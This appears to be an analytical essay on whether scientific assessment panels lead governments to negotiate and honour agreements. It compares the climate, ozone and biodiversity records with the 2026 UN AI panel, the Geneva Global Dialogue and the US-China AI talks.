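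The complaint about conformity is more serious, and it applies even where governments do not approve the text. Forty experts under pressure to present a common view can hide a dispute as easily as delegates can. Tucker and colleagues, who want more regulation of AI than the institute does, make a similar criticism of the UN panel's preliminary report. They think it hides disagreements the panel was supposed to document. A reader cannot tell whether a "broad consensus" means that 39 members agreed with a finding or only 25. The panel could fix this in its 2027 report, without any government's permission, by saying where members disagreed and why.

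## Whether scientific panels lead governments to agree

Many supporters of a scientific panel on AI expect governments to act on what it finds. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes the UN's arrangement this way: the panel builds the evidence, and the Global Dialogue translates it into direction for policymakers. Her expectation combines four claims:

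1. A panel produces findings that governments share.
2. Those findings lead governments to open negotiations.
3. The negotiations produce an agreement.
4. The agreement changes what governments and companies do.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Climate is the best test because governments have had a scientific panel, negotiations and several agreements, and they have had more than thirty years to act.

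### From Toronto to Paris

Governments were already discussing limits on emissions before the IPCC had published anything. In June 1988 UNEP, WMO and the Canadian government invited about 300 people to a meeting in Toronto. Most were scientific experts, but a few ministers came, including Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland. The participants proposed cutting world emissions to about 20 per cent below the 1988 level by 2005. According to the American Institute of Physics, no group of prestigious scientists had asked governments for such strict and specific targets before. By 2005 emissions were more than a third higher than in 1988.

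Representatives of 66 countries tried to negotiate a limit on carbon dioxide emissions at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in 1989. Most hoped for an agreement like the one governments had just reached on gases that damage the ozone layer, and early drafts would have frozen emissions by 2000. The United States refused to accept a deadline, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union supported it. In the final declaration, the representatives agreed that industrialised countries should stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible".

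The first IPCC report was ready by the Second World Climate Conference in November 1990, where participants called strongly for action. In December the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee, which agreed on the text of a climate convention in May 1992. More than 150 states signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June.

These two years are the best evidence for the first three claims. The American Institute of Physics cites a historian of the negotiations who found it remarkable that governments agreed on anything, given how uncertain the science was and how much money was at stake. He gave much of the credit to the IPCC's report on physical science, which made it harder for the United States and others to argue that uncertainty justified delay.

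But the convention was weak. Most governments wanted mandatory limits on emissions, but the administration of George H. W. Bush would accept only voluntary ones. The negotiators settled on a promise to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without defining the word. Few governments then did more than encourage cheap improvements in energy efficiency.

In Kyoto in 1997, rich countries accepted binding cuts in emissions, while developing countries were exempt. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty with such an exemption, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia joined. Russia did not need to cut its emissions to comply, because they had already fallen well below its limit as its industry shrank after the Soviet collapse.

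Delegates met in The Hague in late 2000 to write the detailed rules for the Kyoto Protocol. They already knew the main conclusions of the IPCC's third report, including that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, but the talks still collapsed, largely over emissions trading and how much credit countries should get for their forests. At Paris in 2015, nearly every government made a pledge, but each chose its own, and none faces a penalty for missing it.

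Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. The fourth step therefore failed most obviously, but much of the trouble began at the third, where negotiators repeatedly reached agreement by leaving out whatever would have forced the largest emitters to change.

The treaties may still have had some effect. The European Union began requiring permits for emissions in 2005, and global emissions grew more slowly in the decade after Paris than in the decade before it. But cheaper solar power and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry would have slowed emissions growth in any case, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the treaties.

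### Other reasons for the early success

Outside events and political pressure helped the IPCC a good deal between 1988 and 1992. The United States, whose cooperation was indispensable, had an exceptionally hot and dry summer in 1988 that worried the public. That September Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, became the first major world leader to take a firm position on global warming. Green parties were gaining influence in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. Small island states argued passionately for strong statements because they had learned that rising seas could submerge them completely.

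Diplomats negotiating on climate also had the recent example of ozone to copy. In both cases, they first signed a framework convention without limits and then added limits in a protocol. The American Institute of Physics also credits the spread of democracy, because democratic governments were used to settling matters through open debate and negotiation. This explanation is too general to explain the timing of a particular treaty, but it may help explain why so many governments were comfortable with the process.

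The IPCC can take only limited credit for the second step, because governments were already considering a treaty before it reported. The General Assembly had asked it in December 1988 what a climate convention might contain, and the governments at Noordwijk were arguing about targets nine months before its report. The report removed a respectable reason for postponing a treaty, which may have been as useful as persuading governments to consider one, but only because many of them already wanted to negotiate.

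### Ozone and biodiversity

Governments moved much faster on ozone. They began policy discussions in 1982, and in March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists then reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to restrict chlorofluorocarbons.

The Montreal Protocol cost comparatively little. A few chemical companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. According to the American Institute of Physics, the restrictions saved the world economy money in the long run. Governments signed before the decisive measurements linking the chemicals to the Antarctic ozone hole were announced. The protocol's own expert panels also came later, to advise governments on tightening limits they had already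 accepted.

Governments signed a biodiversity treaty at Rio in 1992 but did not create an intergovernmental panel on the subject until 2012. In 2010 they adopted 20 targets for the following decade and fully met none. In its first global assessment, in 2019, the panel warned that about a million species were at risk of extinction. Governments agreed on new targets in 2022, including protecting 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. The assessment probably influenced those targets, but it is too early to say whether it has improved what governments do.

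These cases make it hard to defend the strongest version of Pouget and colleagues' claim that shared scientific understanding is a precondition for progress. Governments can sign a treaty before they have a standing panel, though they still need some common knowledge, which ozone scientists and ecologists had supplied in other ways. Having a panel also does not distinguish success from failure, because the climate negotiations had one from the start and emissions kept rising.

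### Which conditions matter, and how AI compares

Ozone differed from the other two problems in ways that made restraint easier.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Biodiversity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few chemical companies | Most industries in every country | Millions of farmers, loggers and fishers | Few developers of leading models, but very many users |
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes were available | High, especially for fossil fuel producers | High where people need land | Low for some safeguards, high for limits on advanced models |
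| Visible harm | A hole over Antarctica | Hard to separate from natural variation at first | Visible locally, slow globally | Visible for deepfakes and break-ins, not for a catastrophe |
| Ease of verification | Factories and trade records | Good for fuel, poor for forests | Poor in many places | Possible for large data centres, difficult for what happens inside them |

The most encouraging similarity between AI and ozone is the small number of producers. UN News' *'The science is here'*, which summarizes the panel's findings, notes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover most of the leading developers. But if either government refused, the other 191 members of the UN could do little to make up for its absence. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so a limit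 would have to apply before publication.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. António Guterres said at the opening in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. DuPont could sell substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, but AI companies have no obvious substitute for their product. A country that gave up chlorofluorocarbons also lost little if its rivals kept using them, whereas a government that slows its AI developers may fear that a rival will gain a permanent military or economic lead.

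Some restraints, such as those in the child safety pledge Guterres proposed in Geneva, would cost companies far less than a limit on how capable their models may become. The pledge would ban AI-generated sexual images of children, require safety tests for systems children can use, and connect a child in distress to human support. Few companies would lose much by refusing to generate such images, and the harm is easy to understand. The testing requirement would cost companies more than the other two measures.

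Verification is easier for hardware than for software. Large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can keep records of where advanced chips go. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an American plan to certify shipments of semiconductors and other goods, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The plan is meant to speed up trade among partners, but similar records could help inspectors check a future agreement. Inspectors could not use them to tell what a company was training or whether it had removed a safeguard.

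Finlay cites aviation as an example of what shared foundations can achieve. In 1944 governments created a UN agency to replace a patchwork of national rules, and accident rates later fell sharply. Aviation is a good model for problems where almost everyone gains from having the same rules, since a country that ignored them would mainly make things harder for its own airlines. Agreeing on terms for AI incidents or formats for test results is a problem of this kind. Agreeing on limits for advanced models is different, because a government may gain by breaking them while others comply.

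If these conditions explain past agreements, we would expect governments to agree on child safety and incident reporting well before they agree to limit advanced AI. If they adopt a binding limit on advanced AI in the next few years without much progress on those two easier subjects, that would be good evidence against this explanation.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

More than 3,000 people attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs gave lower figures of 2,200 people and over 100 countries. Even on the lower count, more than half of the UN's members took part.

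They did not negotiate an agreement, and the organisers had not asked them to. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said the aim was to understand differences and look for areas of convergence. He and his fellow co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, found four, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
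- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring people together.

None of the four items on the list mentions loss of control or the difficulty of testing AI models, although the UN panel had written about both. Governments are very unlikely to object to the list or to have to change anything they do because of it.

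The meeting had some practical results. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that UN agencies added a page listing training and fellowships to an existing directory of more than 1,000 UN projects on AI. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI skills, and Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a fund. These measures may well help poorer countries, but they depend little on the panel's findings about risk.

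Officials and commentators did cite the panel. Its co-chairs presented their report on the opening day, and Guterres told delegates that they now had "a shared base of evidence". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the meeting drew on the panel's work. At a briefing before the report appeared, the UAE Mission to the UN had welcomed the panel's neutral expertise and said it was proud that an Emirati was a member.

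Governments seem to have arrived at the meeting with their priorities already set. According to Brookings, they ranked capacity-building first in consultations beforehand, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The four areas of convergence lean towards capacity-building. The panel had written at length about unequal access, so governments could quote it without changing their minds. Neither Chatham House nor CADE names a government that changed its position because of the report.

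Participants at a discussion of the meeting later that month were more positive, and several thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the panel for replacing a competition of opinions with a consensus based on evidence. This is modest support for the first step, since an institution in one of the two leading AI powers accepts the report as common ground. But Fudan's praise focuses on fairness to developing countries and on Chinese developers' open models. An American reader could accept the same report for different reasons, which would still leave the two with little to negotiate about.

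A delegation in Geneva could ignore most of the report's findings without anyone noticing, although Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at its launch that they were now "impossible to set aside". Chatham House expects the UN process to be most useful for technical cooperation among countries outside the US-China rivalry. It cites Costa Rica's proposal for a basic set of shared terms, risk categories and incident reports by 2027.

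### What governments agreed on, and why

Governments made several other agreements on AI in the summer of 2026, mostly about who would get the technology. In June, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach. The statement came out of a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in China. In early September, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, issued a consensus statement that supported innovation and training for workers, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

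None of these agreements needed a scientific assessment of risk. Governments wanted chips, models and investment, and could see what they would gain by signing.

An older agreement is closer to what supporters of a panel hope for. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy on 17 May 2024. Britain published the interim version of Bengio's report the same day, so the report cannot have led to the treaty. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty that September. As with biodiversity, some governments were ready to sign a broad text before an international assessment existed.

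The talks between the United States and China are more interesting because they concern AI's dangers and involve the two countries that matter most. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), Beijing confirmed in May that the two would hold a formal dialogue on AI, and both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. The UN panel published nothing until July, and the Hugging Face break-in was not yet public, so neither can explain the first decision to hold talks. Bengio's second report was already available and covers the same dangers, but the two governments' own experts had covered them too, and there is no good evidence that the report prompted the talks.

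The break-in was widely known by the autumn, when the two governments agreed to go ahead, and it may have added urgency. At Brookings' July discussion, one participant said it was a reason to be more alarmed about how little outsiders know of companies' internal precautions. The panel published its brief on the incident two months later. Policymakers can evidently hear about an accident well before they receive an assessment of it, though the assessment may help them understand what happened.

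*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised both governments to keep the talks modest by exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leaving out export controls. It also recommended that senior officials attend alongside technical experts, and pointed to a 2024 meeting in Geneva that had stalled. This advice fits the conditions in the table, since both governments can reduce these dangers without giving up much.

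The panel's findings have had little influence on American policy at the UN. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States opposed multilateral governance of AI in a Security Council debate in September 2025. The panel had no members until months later. A domestic executive order of June 2026, which also preceded the panel's report, created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release.

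Participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from the General Assembly in September unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on a specific problem. They were largely right. Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech there, and only 22 countries supported the declaration on keeping AI under human control.

The assessments have had more effect on domestic law. Brookings reports that a California law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents draws partly on the International AI Safety Report. New York and California have since coordinated on what counts as an incident. Some participants said that the report's main risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide how officials there track problems.

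This evidence is second-hand and comes from a meeting summary that does not name the speakers, and a shared category does not guarantee a strict rule. It is still the best sign so far that an AI assessment has affected what governments do. The experts had this influence without a treaty, so Finlay's route through the Global Dialogue may not be the most important one. Legislators who need a definition can take it from a credible report, even if their country's diplomats are not negotiating.

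### Events that could test the four claims

| Date | Event | Claim it tests | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | The UN panel's first comprehensive report | A panel produces shared findings | Governments that distrust each other, or the panel, use the same findings | Each government quotes only what suits it |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Findings open negotiations | Governments use the findings to begin talks on a specific measure | They repeat the general conclusions of Geneva |
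| 2027 | Next AI summit, Geneva | Negotiations produce an agreement | The United States and China both accept a specific commitment on risk | One of them stays out, or the text commits nobody |
| February 2029 | End of the first panel members' terms | Agreements change conduct | Companies or governments have changed their practice to comply | Practice follows competition and accidents as before |

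The second Dialogue could be the last. The Assembly's resolution, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reprints, schedules meetings only for 2026 and 2027, although the word "initially" allows for more. The panel's mandate runs longer, so it could outlast the meetings it writes for. Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027, cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, but Chatham House warns that the Dialogue could become a low priority.

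A serious accident shortly before any of these dates would make the result harder to interpret, because ministers might be reacting to the news. The most convincing evidence of the panel's influence would be government action on a problem that had caused no scandal. For example, a government might require companies to test their safeguards in local languages, citing the panel's finding that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in those languages.
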